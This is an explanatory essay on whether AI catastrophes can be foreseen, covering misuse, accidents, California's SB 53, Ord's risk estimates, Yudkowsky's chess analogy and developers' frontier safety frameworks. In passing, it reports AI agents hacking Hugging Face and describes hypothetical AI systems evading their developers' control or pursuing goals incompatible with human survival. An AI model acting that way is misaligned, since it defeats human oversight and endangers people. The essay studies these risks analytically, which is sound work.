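# Unexpected routes to AI catastrophe, and whether they can be foreseen

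## What "unanticipated" means for AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an artificial intelligence system causes mass death or lasting damage to society, or helps people cause it. Nothing on that scale has happened yet, so people who study the subject mostly argue about what could happen. A common claim is that the worst harm will come from something few people are watching for. The usual examples are a person with no training in biology who builds a lethal pathogen with a chatbot's help, and a war that begins because automated military systems react to an error before any leader can step in.

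These are odd examples, because both have been in print for years. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, a September 2026 Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, lists nuclear war and bioweapons first among the "more widely discussed doomsday scenarios". Someone has already thought of a danger that appears in a newspaper explainer. So either the claim is wrong, or "unanticipated" means something weaker than "missing from every list". It usually means something weaker, and people use the word for several situations that have little in common.

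### What the early lists contained

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was one of the early attempts at a list. Its 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, security firms and OpenAI, and the work grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The report covers only deliberate attacks using technology that already existed in some form or seemed plausible within five years. Much of it is a catalogue of short scenarios, some told as fiction. In one, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside joins the other cleaning robots at a ministry, works normally for a while, then recognises the finance minister, drives up to her and explodes.

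Brundage and colleagues partly anticipated the risk that AI could help a novice make a pathogen. Their catalogue includes AI that gives low-skill individuals attack capabilities which used to take high skill, and people now worry about this mechanism in biology. But their example is a self-aiming sniper rifle, and none of their scenarios involves a pathogen. They discussed biology mainly as a precedent. They admired how biologists had debated publishing experiments that make organisms more dangerous, and thought AI researchers could learn from it. They also mentioned accidental conflicts "spiraling out of control due to the use of ever-faster autonomous weapons". They called such threats real and urgent, but put them outside the scope of the work because they don't involve malice.

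Five years later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) named both dangers explicitly, with bioterrorism first among the malicious uses of AI. By then the public had ChatGPT, a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next and can as a result answer questions and give instructions in ordinary language. The overview cites an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and treats the chance of an engineered pandemic as proportional to that number. On this reasoning, if AI assistants multiply the number by a hundred, they multiply the risk by a hundred too. This assumes that skill is what holds attackers back and that the newcomers are as likely to attack as the people who already could, neither of which is obvious. The overview also warns of automated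 warfare in which "accidents can spiral out of control before humans have the chance to intervene".

Whether anyone anticipated the novice's pathogen in 2018 depends on how specifically one describes it. The claim that AI would let unskilled people do skilled harm was in print by then, and the claim that a chatbot would coach someone through making a virus was in print by 2023. Nobody has published the full chain of actors, tools and events that would lead from a particular model to a particular outbreak, and one hopes nobody will. Any event can look foreseen if described loosely enough, or unforeseen if described in enough detail, so a reasonable test is whether the warning was specific enough for somebody to act on. By that test, the sniper rifle was not much of a warning to people who work on disease.

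### Four meanings of the word

In its strongest sense, an unanticipated catastrophe is a kind of harm that nobody has named, often called an unknown unknown. Even a careful person listing the dangers of science in 1850 could not have included nuclear war, because nobody yet knew that atoms had nuclei. Nobody can give a current example, because a harm that has been named no longer qualifies. People who list AI's dangers acknowledge that there may be others they can't name. Brundage and colleagues expected that other malicious uses would "undoubtedly be invented", and Hendrycks and colleagues thought that AI might help to create dangerous technology "we cannot presently imagine".

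Much more often, people have named the harm, but it arrives by a route they did not expect. For example, the 2018 catalogue includes a propaganda scenario with realistic fake footage of state leaders making inflammatory remarks. While it was still being written, "deepfakes" appeared in large numbers on Reddit, but they were face-swapped adult videos, labelled as fictitious. The technology was the same as in the scenario, but the people using it, their motives and the place where it spread were all different, so someone guarding elections would have been watching the wrong people and places.

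Other harms are foreseen but neglected. People in computer security have long known that attackers exploit software its owners have failed to update, yet Brundage and colleagues observed that most users remained vulnerable to even these simple attacks. Such an attack succeeds because nobody did the dull work of preventing it, though the victim may well say that nobody saw it coming.

Finally, a harm can come earlier than people expected, before safeguards are ready, or later, when people may have stopped paying for them. In a survey of attendees at Black Hat, a computer-security conference, 62% thought that attackers would use AI within the next twelve months. The 2018 catalogue reported no known, publicly documented case, but cautioned that this proved little, since investigators often can't tell whether a phishing campaign is the work of AI, human labour or simple automation. Timing is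 therefore hard to check even afterwards. People still make such forecasts. The Los Angeles Times quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warning in September 2026 that a swarm of AI systems could be capable of "taking over" the internet within months.

People can also name a danger without knowing how likely or severe it is. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, drew on the regulation scholar Julia Black to argue that some AI technologies present "deep uncertainties" rather than risks, because nobody can calculate the likelihood or severity of the bad outcome. This is a problem for the European Union's AI Act, which, as Fry describes it, requires the makers of high-risk systems to estimate the likelihood of harm under intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". An engineered pandemic, for example, has been a recognized danger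 for years, but its probability is still highly uncertain. It is a known danger of unknown size rather than an unknown unknown, and treating the two as the same causes a fair amount of confusion.

The novice's pathogen and the accidental war are too well known to be surprises in the strongest sense, but they could still be surprises in the weaker ones. A company might test whether its chatbot helps with known viruses while an attacker gets the decisive help from somewhere else, or a government might read the warnings, agree with them and fund nothing. These failures need different remedies. More imagination would help with an unexpected route, but not with neglect, where people had already identified the risk and not funded work to reduce it.

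### Unanticipated by whom

An event is unanticipated only by particular people or organisations, and others may have foreseen it. Hendrycks and colleagues retell an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 that shows how much two sides' knowledge can differ. US warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The ships' crews knew the purpose of the charges, but the submarine's crew, out of radio contact and carrying a nuclear torpedo, did not know whether a world war had already begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire, but the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it.

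With AI the gap is usually between developers and everyone else. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the 2018 catalogue, so Anthropic could hardly claim that its chief executive had never considered AI-assisted attacks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic because he thought that it and its competitors were acting irresponsibly, wrote in September 2026 that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" of how AI would end humanity. Many people may therefore expect a catastrophe without having any route in mind, which is of little use to them. Others doubt that the routes are real. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments were "sci-fi" and that they helped the companies to recruit. He may be wrong, but he is right to want more than a place on a list,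 because a route can be listed simply because someone thought of it, whether or not it is likely.

The law can widen the gap between what insiders and the public are able to foresee. California's Senate Bill 53 is the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, and exempts those summaries from California's public records law. A developer and a state agency could therefore anticipate a danger that takes the public by surprise.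 Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, but they may redact them to protect trade secrets and security.

### Misuse, accident and misaligned behaviour

Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to do harm. An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in the system or by how people and organisations rely on it. Misaligned behaviour is an AI system pursuing something its developers and users did not want, for instance by acting without authorisation or evading their oversight.

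The novice's pathogen is plainly misuse. The accidental war is harder to classify. Its immediate cause is an accident, but militaries put a fast, error-prone system in charge because each fears a rival will automate first. Hendrycks and colleagues give this kind of pressure its own category, the "AI race", alongside malicious use, organisational accidents and "rogue AIs". They call it a structural cause, because competition pushes everyone to deploy unsafe systems even though this is in no one's interest. People looking for malicious actors or faulty code will tend to miss it.

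The danger also depends on what the system can do. A language model that only answers questions may be enough for misuse, because a human can act on the answers. Misaligned behaviour is dangerous mainly when the system itself can act, as AI agents can. An agent is typically a language model connected to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and it works through a long series of steps towards a goal with little human checking. It can do damage without malice. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a very capable AI told to make as many paper clips as possible treats people as obstacles and turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories.

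### How much harm makes a catastrophe

In most of this debate a catastrophe means mass death or lasting damage to society. Legal definitions start much lower. In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

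- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

At the upper end of the scale, Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word "existential" for catastrophes from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. They also describe the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, in which the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and, by their count, seriously injured 5,800. If an advanced model had given the cult expert help, the injuries alone would have passed California's threshold a hundred times over, but the attack would still have come nowhere near ending civilisation. A cyberattack that hurt nobody could also pass the threshold if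 it did enough financial damage. On Fry's account, the EU's AI Act sorts systems mainly by what people use them for, banning some uses and setting strict requirements for others, such as critical infrastructure, so it has no casualty threshold to compare with California's. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, in which they set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Two people who disagree about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe may therefore have different numbers of deaths in mind.

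Of the two standard examples, the pathogen fits the Californian definition almost word for word, but the accidental war seems to fall outside it. If a commander follows a model's bad advice, the model has not helped to create or release a weapon, acted without oversight, or escaped anyone's control. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that a specialised military system might not reach.

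SB 53 also limits catastrophic risks to "foreseeable" ones, so a harm that no developer could reasonably have foreseen doesn't count, however many people it kills. Companies must report some unforeseen incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, but only after they happen. That may be the best a statute can do, since it is hard to order a company to assess a danger nobody can describe. Whether it is good enough depends on where the worst harm is likely to come from, and there are three main positions. Some people think the worst harm will come from a source few are watching, so work on familiar dangers will partly miss it. Others think people can identify the serious threats in advance and test for them. A third group would rely little on predictions and focus on detecting, absorbing and recovering from harm whatever its source.

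## The case that the worst harm will come from an unexpected direction

People who say that the worst harm from AI will come from an unexpected direction usually mean one of two things. The weak claim is that ordinary misuse and mistakes will cause the worst harm while the public, the press and the AI companies are preoccupied with rogue AI (systems that turn against people). The strong claim is that the worst harm will come from an unknown unknown, a danger that nobody has identified. The weak claim could be true even if somebody had already named every danger, so evidence for it does little to support the strong claim.

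### The weak claim: people are watching the wrong danger

The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz made the weak claim in his newsletter, Big Technology, in autumn 2026. OpenAI's AI agents had recently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Kantrowitz thought the story drew so much attention because it resembled science fiction. He wrote that a likelier disaster "involves humans using AI to cause chaos, or worse", such as a catastrophic hack by people using AI, a new pathogen made with guidance from AI, or a war that a military starts because of an AI-manipulated signal. Hacking worried him most, and he cited cases of it. A 26-year-old allegedly broke into several South Korean banks with a Chinese open-source AI tool and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Another group used models from three companies to attack more than 400 financial targets in Latin America,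 and obtained passwords and backdoors.

In an angrier article for The Intercept, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) argued that the industry, politicians and the press were "transfixed by one question", whether rogue AI would end humanity, but few people were asking that question about the US Department of Defense. His main evidence was a news report that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of a language model's error. He compared the AI companies' own incidents to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it in a test. The malfunction is alarming, but nobody would conclude that the missile had bad intentions.

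The two journalists disagree about what people are neglecting. Kantrowitz considers the AI-assisted pathogen a pressing danger, whereas Biddle considers it part of the vague speculation that distracts people from the military. The weak claim is therefore several claims about neglect, and each needs checking separately.

The claim that pathogens and hacking are neglected looks wrong, at least among professionals. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and Europe, names four key risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Only the last is about rogue AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer published at the height of the alarm in September 2026, gives as much weight to people who weaponise AI as to AI that escapes human control. The Los Angeles Times article reported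 that many AI researchers worry less about AI deciding to end humanity than about people using it to wipe out their adversaries.

Biddle's complaint is stronger, because none of OpenAI's four categories obviously covers an officer who believes a wrong answer from an AI, and California's SB 53 seems to omit that case too. So the weak claim is more convincing about military error than about the misuse Kantrowitz mainly had in mind.

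Even if ordinary misuse is common, it may not do the *worst* damage. The bank hacks show that people already use AI for crime, but as Kantrowitz acknowledges, no hack so far has brought down a major institution. Frequent small harms are a poor guide to rare enormous ones. Most fires in a city may start in kitchens, but an explosion at the fuel depot could still destroy the city. So even if the weak claim is right about next year's losses, it could be wrong about the worst loss of the century.

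One argument for this view is psychological. In *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good-story bias". If people's sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overrate dangers that make good plots and underrate dull ones. They would worry too much about an AI that schemes against its makers, for example, and too little about an analyst who passes on a bad summary. This is a reason to take dull scenarios more seriously, but it doesn't show that any particular one is likely. It also doesn't clearly favour Kantrowitz's examples, since plagues and accidental nuclear wars have been popular film subjects for decades.

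### The strong claim: nobody has imagined the worst harm

It is hard to find anyone who claims outright that the worst harm from AI will come from an unexpected direction. Most people who come close say only that the existing lists of risks are incomplete. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, ends its survey of AI's risks with "a catchall for unknown unknowns". His examples include an AI that invents a religion and converts millions of people, and AI systems that tell their users what to do and say at every moment. He concedes that nobody could make such a list complete. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Neither said that the unknown risks would be the worst ones.

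The strong claim is that the worst harm will come from an unexpected direction. Defending it requires showing that unlisted dangers exist and that they outweigh the listed ones. Four arguments lend it some support, but they provide much better evidence that unlisted dangers exist than of how large they are.

### Old lists kept a place for the unknown

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts existential risks into four classes. In a "bang" humanity suddenly goes extinct, in a "crunch" it survives but never reaches its potential, in a "shriek" it achieves only a narrow sliver of a desirable future, and in a "whimper" an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things worth valuing. The list of risks in each class includes "something unforeseen". Bostrom thought it "would be foolish to be confident" that people had already imagined every significant risk. One reason is that scientists keep discovering strange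 physical phenomena, so even if every physics disaster imagined so far turned out to be impossible, there could still be a more realistic one that nobody has thought of.

Bostrom also ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, though he offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He put "Something unforeseen" seventh of eleven, below the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, a badly programmed superintelligence and an engineered virus, and above natural disease and asteroids.

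In his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. He included a separate estimate for unforeseen dangers caused by people.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
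| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other anthropogenic risks, such as nanotechnology and dystopias | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |

On these figures, unforeseen risks are as dangerous as engineered pandemics, about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, and a third as dangerous as unaligned AI. They make up a little more than a sixth of the total if one simply adds the rows. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the true figure for unforeseen risks might be anywhere from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, and only the very top of that range matches his central estimate for AI. The figure also covers every human technology, so it does not estimate how much unforeseen harm AI in particular will do. Ord took unforeseen risks very seriously,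 but he did not conclude that they were the greatest danger.

It isn't obvious where such a number could come from. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN just after giving his own estimate that people who put probabilities on AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling". The research group AI Impacts has raised the concern that when someone's answers to many separate questions about disaster are suspiciously correlated, the person may be reporting the same general gloom each time rather than thinking about each question. Estimates of the unforeseen are especially open to this problem because they include no mechanism that a critic could examine.

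History offers better support. As recently as 1900, someone carefully listing threats to humanity would have missed nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI, and the last two account for most of the risk from named causes in Ord's table. Writers imagined two of these threats early. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, and artificial workers exterminate humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, but nobody could have done much with either warning at the time.

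The more recent record gives less support to the strong claim. Ord's book came out 18 years after Bostrom's paper, and nearly every danger it assessed was already in the paper, though Bostrom mentioned some of them only to set them aside. The main change was in the ranking. Nanotechnology, which topped Bostrom's list of bangs, became one part of Ord's "other" category, while AI rose to first place. Eighteen years is a short time, and two philosophers at the same university are hardly independent sources. Still, someone who had used Bostrom's list to prepare in 2002 would have been misled far more by its ranking than by anything it left out.

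### Complex systems fail in ways their designers did not list

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 prompted the sociologist Charles Perrow to write *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties make some systems prone to accidents however carefully people run them. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that each event follows quickly from the last, with little slack, so nobody has time to work out what is happening. In a system with both properties, several small failures will eventually combine into a large one. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

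At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control room light made it appear closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Either fault alone would probably have been just a nuisance, but together they helped wreck the reactor. Adding safety devices doesn't always help, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had installed for safety came loose and blocked the coolant flow.

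Perrow wrote long before anyone connected AI agents to email, software repositories and each other, but such networks seem to have both of the properties he described. One agent's output becomes another's instructions, and the agents can take hundreds of steps before a supervisor has read the first. A list of failures written in advance would probably miss some of the important ones.

However, Perrow's argument supports a narrower claim than the strong one, namely that familiar harms will come by unexpected routes. People already feared a meltdown at a nuclear plant, but nobody had listed the path that led to the one at Three Mile Island. The argument is also no basis for predicting how large the harm will be, and Three Mile Island released little radiation.

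Other researchers doubt that the accidents are inevitable. Studies of "high-reliability organisations", such as air traffic control and the crews of aircraft carriers, found that some complex and fast-moving operations go for years with very few serious accidents. The researchers credit constant training, backup systems and rules that let junior staff halt an operation. Perrow's followers can answer that a good record may partly be luck, which is hard to judge when accidents are very rare. Both sides could agree on slowing the system down. A pause between an agent's decision and its effect gives people time to notice a problem, even one they had not foreseen.

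### Experts surprised by their own tool

One well-documented surprise comes from drug discovery. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used AI to search for new medicines. The organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited it to speak about how such AI could be misused. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's researchers and their co-authors wrote that "the thought had never previously struck us", despite having worked with such tools for decades. When the company looked into the question, its software proposed tens of thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours. Nobody made any of them. The resulting paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and a colleague (2022), called the experience a wake-up call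 and pointed out that people in the field receive no training in thinking about misuse.

If a tool's builders can go that long without noticing what it can do, their own list of its dangers isn't worth much. But the conference organisers had already thought of the question, which is why they sent the invitation. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author from King's College London, had also been writing about this kind of threat. In December 2020 she warned that new technologies might make novel biological weapons possible, as Hendrix noted in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons*. It took only one invitation to bring the arms-control specialists who had this worry together with the software developers who had the tool. The case is good evidence that experts overlook things outside their speciality, but it does little to show that the worst dangers are ones nobody has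 thought of.

Bostrom's paper has a closer example. Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice, as pest control, accidentally created a mouse virus that killed every animal it infected. Nobody had asked them to look for a danger, but their discovery did not add a new kind of threat to Bostrom's list. He used it to illustrate the engineered virus, which was already a familiar worry.

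### Defences leave the undefended risks behind

The third argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose people have named ten threats that together carry a 10% chance of catastrophe over some period, and the unnamed threats carry another 2%. These numbers are invented, and adding the chances together is a simplification. Governments and companies then cut the combined risk from the named threats to 1%, but do nothing about the unnamed ones because they don't know what those are.

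| | Before the defences | After the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named threats together | 10% | 1% |
| All unlisted threats | 2% | 2% |
| Total risk | 12% | 3% |
| Unlisted share of the total | 17% | 67% |

If a catastrophe now happens, it will probably be one that nobody had listed, because reducing the listed threats raises the share of the remaining risk that comes from unlisted ones. The work on listed threats still cut the total risk by three quarters, so a surprising catastrophe would not prove that this work was wasted or that forecasters had been looking in the wrong places.

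The example assumes that the unlisted risk is 2%, and its conclusion depends heavily on that figure. If the true figure were 0.1%, the same defences would raise the unlisted share from about 1% to only 9%. Even with the original numbers, defences must remove more than 80% of the named risk before unlisted threats make up more than half of what remains. Nobody has shown that present defences against engineered pandemics or accidental war are anywhere near that effective. Fry's complaint about deep uncertainty also applies to any attempt to replace the assumed probabilities in the table with real ones.

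So far the unlisted risk has stayed constant, but attackers can adapt. If one route is blocked, they may look for another, preferably one that nobody is guarding. Suppose 3 of the 9 percentage points of risk that the defences removed reappear on unlisted routes. The unlisted risk is then 5% and the total is 6%, so the unlisted share is 83%. The defences have still halved the total. They would be useless only if all 9 points reappeared, which would require every attacker to find an equally deadly alternative. Accidents don't shift to unlisted routes in this way, because nobody is choosing the route.

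With the same numbers, a general measure that halved every risk, listed or not, would have removed 6 points before the defences, compared with 9 for the work on named threats. Afterwards, eliminating the named threats completely would remove only 1 more point, while the general measure would remove 1.5. On these assumptions it makes sense to deal with the known threats first and to put more into general resilience as they shrink, although people often use the argument about unexpected harm to disparage lists of threats.

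### A more capable opponent's moves are unpredictable

The last argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves. In any position, he could only guess a good move, and his guess would be the same for both. But he thinks Kasparov is more likely to win, and that prediction is testable because Kasparov could lose. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict each turn but is confident about where the car will end up.

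People who fear a superintelligent AI apply the same reasoning to it. If an AI were far more capable than people and pursued a goal incompatible with human survival, people could expect to lose without being able to predict how. Any list of its possible attacks would include only those that people, being less capable, could think of.

As Yudkowsky says, the argument works only if the passenger knows where the driver wants to go and trusts the driver's ability to get there. Both conditions are disputed in the case of AI. The chess comparison can't show that anyone will build an AI that can outplay people, or that such an AI would want to harm them. It also doesn't apply to accidents, which involve no opponent, or to a novice with a chatbot, who lacks a grandmaster's skill.

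Even where the conditions hold, an unpredictable move may be one that people have already imagined. Kasparov wins with legal moves, most of which any club player has seen before. A very capable AI might likewise use a stolen password if that were enough. People could not predict which of many known methods it would choose, or how it would combine them.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the objection that the world's unpredictability limits the value of greater intelligence, because forecast errors grow the further ahead one looks. AI Impacts gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a bumper. After 12 bounces, it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million, so an error the width of an atom has become a couple of centimetres, about the size of the bumper. No intelligence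 could plan a thirteenth bounce. But a good player doesn't need to, because they can watch the ball and use the flippers, just as the driver to the airport can turn around at a closed road. Chaos therefore rules out long plans fixed in advance, but is much less of an obstacle to an opponent that can correct its course.

A weaker player can also change the game before it starts. If Kasparov had to begin without his queen, his chances would fall, and anyone could know that without predicting his moves. Limits on an AI system's access to money, computers or weapons work in a similar way, since they don't depend on a list of everything the system might do with those resources.

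### Whether the strong claim can be tested or used

Critics often say that doom scenarios are vague. Biddle complains that "the details are still fuzzy" for both the AI-made bioweapon and the simultaneous hack of all vital infrastructure. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, conceded the point. But Yudkowsky's argument implies that we should expect vagueness about the route when the opponent is more capable. A vivid, detailed scenario may also be more persuasive than the general claim it illustrates, but it is always less likely, because every added detail is another thing that has to come true.

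That reply shows that a vague warning can be true, but it gives no reason to believe one, since somebody with a baseless fear could say the same. Biddle's own alternative has a similar weakness. He writes that the military's mistake over the Chinese ship "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". The mistake is specific, but the steps from an armed boarding to nuclear war, and then to human extinction, are as vague as anything he criticises. Bostrom noted in 2002 that even an all-out nuclear war might not exterminate humanity.

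A more serious objection is that nothing could count against the strong claim. Whether or not a named danger causes a catastrophe, the claim's defenders can say that the worst is still to come. This is a fair criticism of the claim as people usually state it, but the chess example suggests a repair. Yudkowsky's belief about Kasparov became testable once he tied it to a class of outcomes. Similarly, a defender of the strong claim could publish a list of dangers now, at a fixed level of detail, and predict that most of the serious AI incidents in the next five years will not match any entry. The results would be better evidence about surprises in general than about the single worst one, but the prediction could at least turn out to be false.

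The remaining objection is that a warning about something nobody has imagined doesn't tell anyone what to do. One response is to search for such dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a contest the company ran to find "unknown unknowns", with $25,000 in credits for its services for each of the ten best ideas about catastrophic misuse. It drew hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages. Roughly 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, such as online radicalisation and political influence, which was the first danger OpenAI had listed when it announced the contest. The winning ideas were more varied, and included setting off a financial crisis in a strategically important country, tampering with patients' medication and causing plane crashes through radio interference. OpenAI said the exercise had revealed new types of risk, although most of these are new ways of causing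 familiar harms.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* also listed "seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of its five elements. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework*, concentrates on three "tracked categories" of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Persuasion, the contestants' favourite, is not among them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company now treats a capability as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, though a separate group of research categories covers less understood areas. Nobody can measure a harm they haven't imagined, so a rule like this excludes harms that no one has thought of yet.

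People can act on the strong claim without identifying the unknown danger. They can slow down tightly coupled systems, restrict what AI agents have access to, ask specialists from other fields what the builders have missed, and pay for hospitals and backup systems that help whatever the cause of the disaster. Most of these measures are worth having even if the strong claim is false and unlisted dangers are only a sizeable part of the risk, which is about all the four arguments show.

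## The case that the gravest threats can be named and tested for in advance

People who think the gravest threats can be named in advance usually start with scale. Many things can go wrong with AI, but few of them could kill millions of people. To do that, an attacker, or an AI system acting on its own, would need a pathogen or something else that spreads by itself, weapons that already exist in large numbers, or a way to cut off the power, water and food that cities depend on. Even an original plan has to use something of this kind, which involves steps that nobody can skip. Someone who wants to start an epidemic, for example, must obtain a pathogen, produce it and release it. If the companies that make DNA to order screen those orders, the screening can work even against a plan that no analyst predicted.

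Testing for the gravest threats in advance requires identifying the harms and the steps that most routes to them share, but not every route. In the same way, Yudkowsky would know to guard his king in a chess game against Kasparov even though he can't predict Kasparov's next move. The argument is weaker for AI that escapes human control, because nobody knows which steps such a system would have to take.

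The rest of the case is that naming a danger makes it practical to test for. A company can measure how much its model helps with a named danger, compare that with what a search engine offers, and repeat the test on the next model. It can't test for "something terrible", or find out whether a safeguard makes it less likely. AI developers run these tests under frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie named dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published early ones in late 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body that both companies belong to. More than a dozen companies now have such a framework.

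### From a feared harm to a safeguard

The frameworks use different terms, but most follow roughly the same procedure. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, is a useful example because the company has had to decide several times in 2026 whether a model has reached it.

A developer first chooses a harm to test for. The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for including a harm in a safety framework. The harm must be severe and widespread, there must be a credible path to it, it must be too sudden or irreversible for the developer to wait and react, and the model must add to what existing tools make possible. A new pathogen meets all four, assuming AI could help create it. OpenAI's criteria are similar but also require the harm to be measurable.

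Companies disagree about how much harm counts as severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of twelve developers. Elon Musk's xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's threshold is much higher, at thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

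The next step is a threat model, a written account of who could cause the harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. Analysts can work backwards from a disaster or forwards from what a model can do, and the Forum recommends combining the two. They consult specialists, study how people misused earlier technologies, and run tabletop exercises that simulate an attack. They then settle on a particular kind of attacker, which for CB-2 is a well-resourced team that lacks the rare specialists needed to design and deploy a new weapon. A separate threshold, CB-1, covers known weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides biological risk in a similar way. Its "High" level concerns help that would let people with basic training create known threats, and its "Critical" level includes help that would let experts develop dangerous new ones.

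Developers mostly keep their threat models private. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete scenarios or causal chains, and that xAI's five-step account of how AI might help someone design a biological or chemical weapon was the most detailed in the industry. Secrecy is understandable because a good threat model is partly a plan of attack, but it prevents outsiders from noticing a missing step.

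Once the steps are written down, analysts can look for the one that AI would change. A rich team can buy equipment without a chatbot's help, but it can't so easily get the judgement of the few people who know how to make something new work. CB-2 is about whether a model could replace those people. For a novice, the obstacle may instead be tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing, and whether AI can supply that is a separate dispute.

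Someone then has to build a test of that step. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a report of the kind developers publish about new models, describes a range of biological tests. In some, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Others measured how much it improved people's plans for acquiring a weapon, or whether it could design DNA that would evade the screening of orders. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's most capable model in September 2026, the company ran both automated tests and tests with human participants. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, criticised the reliance on human-run tests. The newest automated CB-2 test known to the reviewers, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Tests with qualified people are usually more realistic, but they are slow and expensive,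 and developers now release models every few months.

Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. According to the Forum, the developer asks whether the model could enable the harm if released without extra protection and, if so, whether that protection would make the risk acceptable. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the company judged that this model, released earlier in 2026, had probably crossed CB-1. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* reports that the company reached the same verdict on its successor, Mythos 5, which fell short of CB-2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 either.

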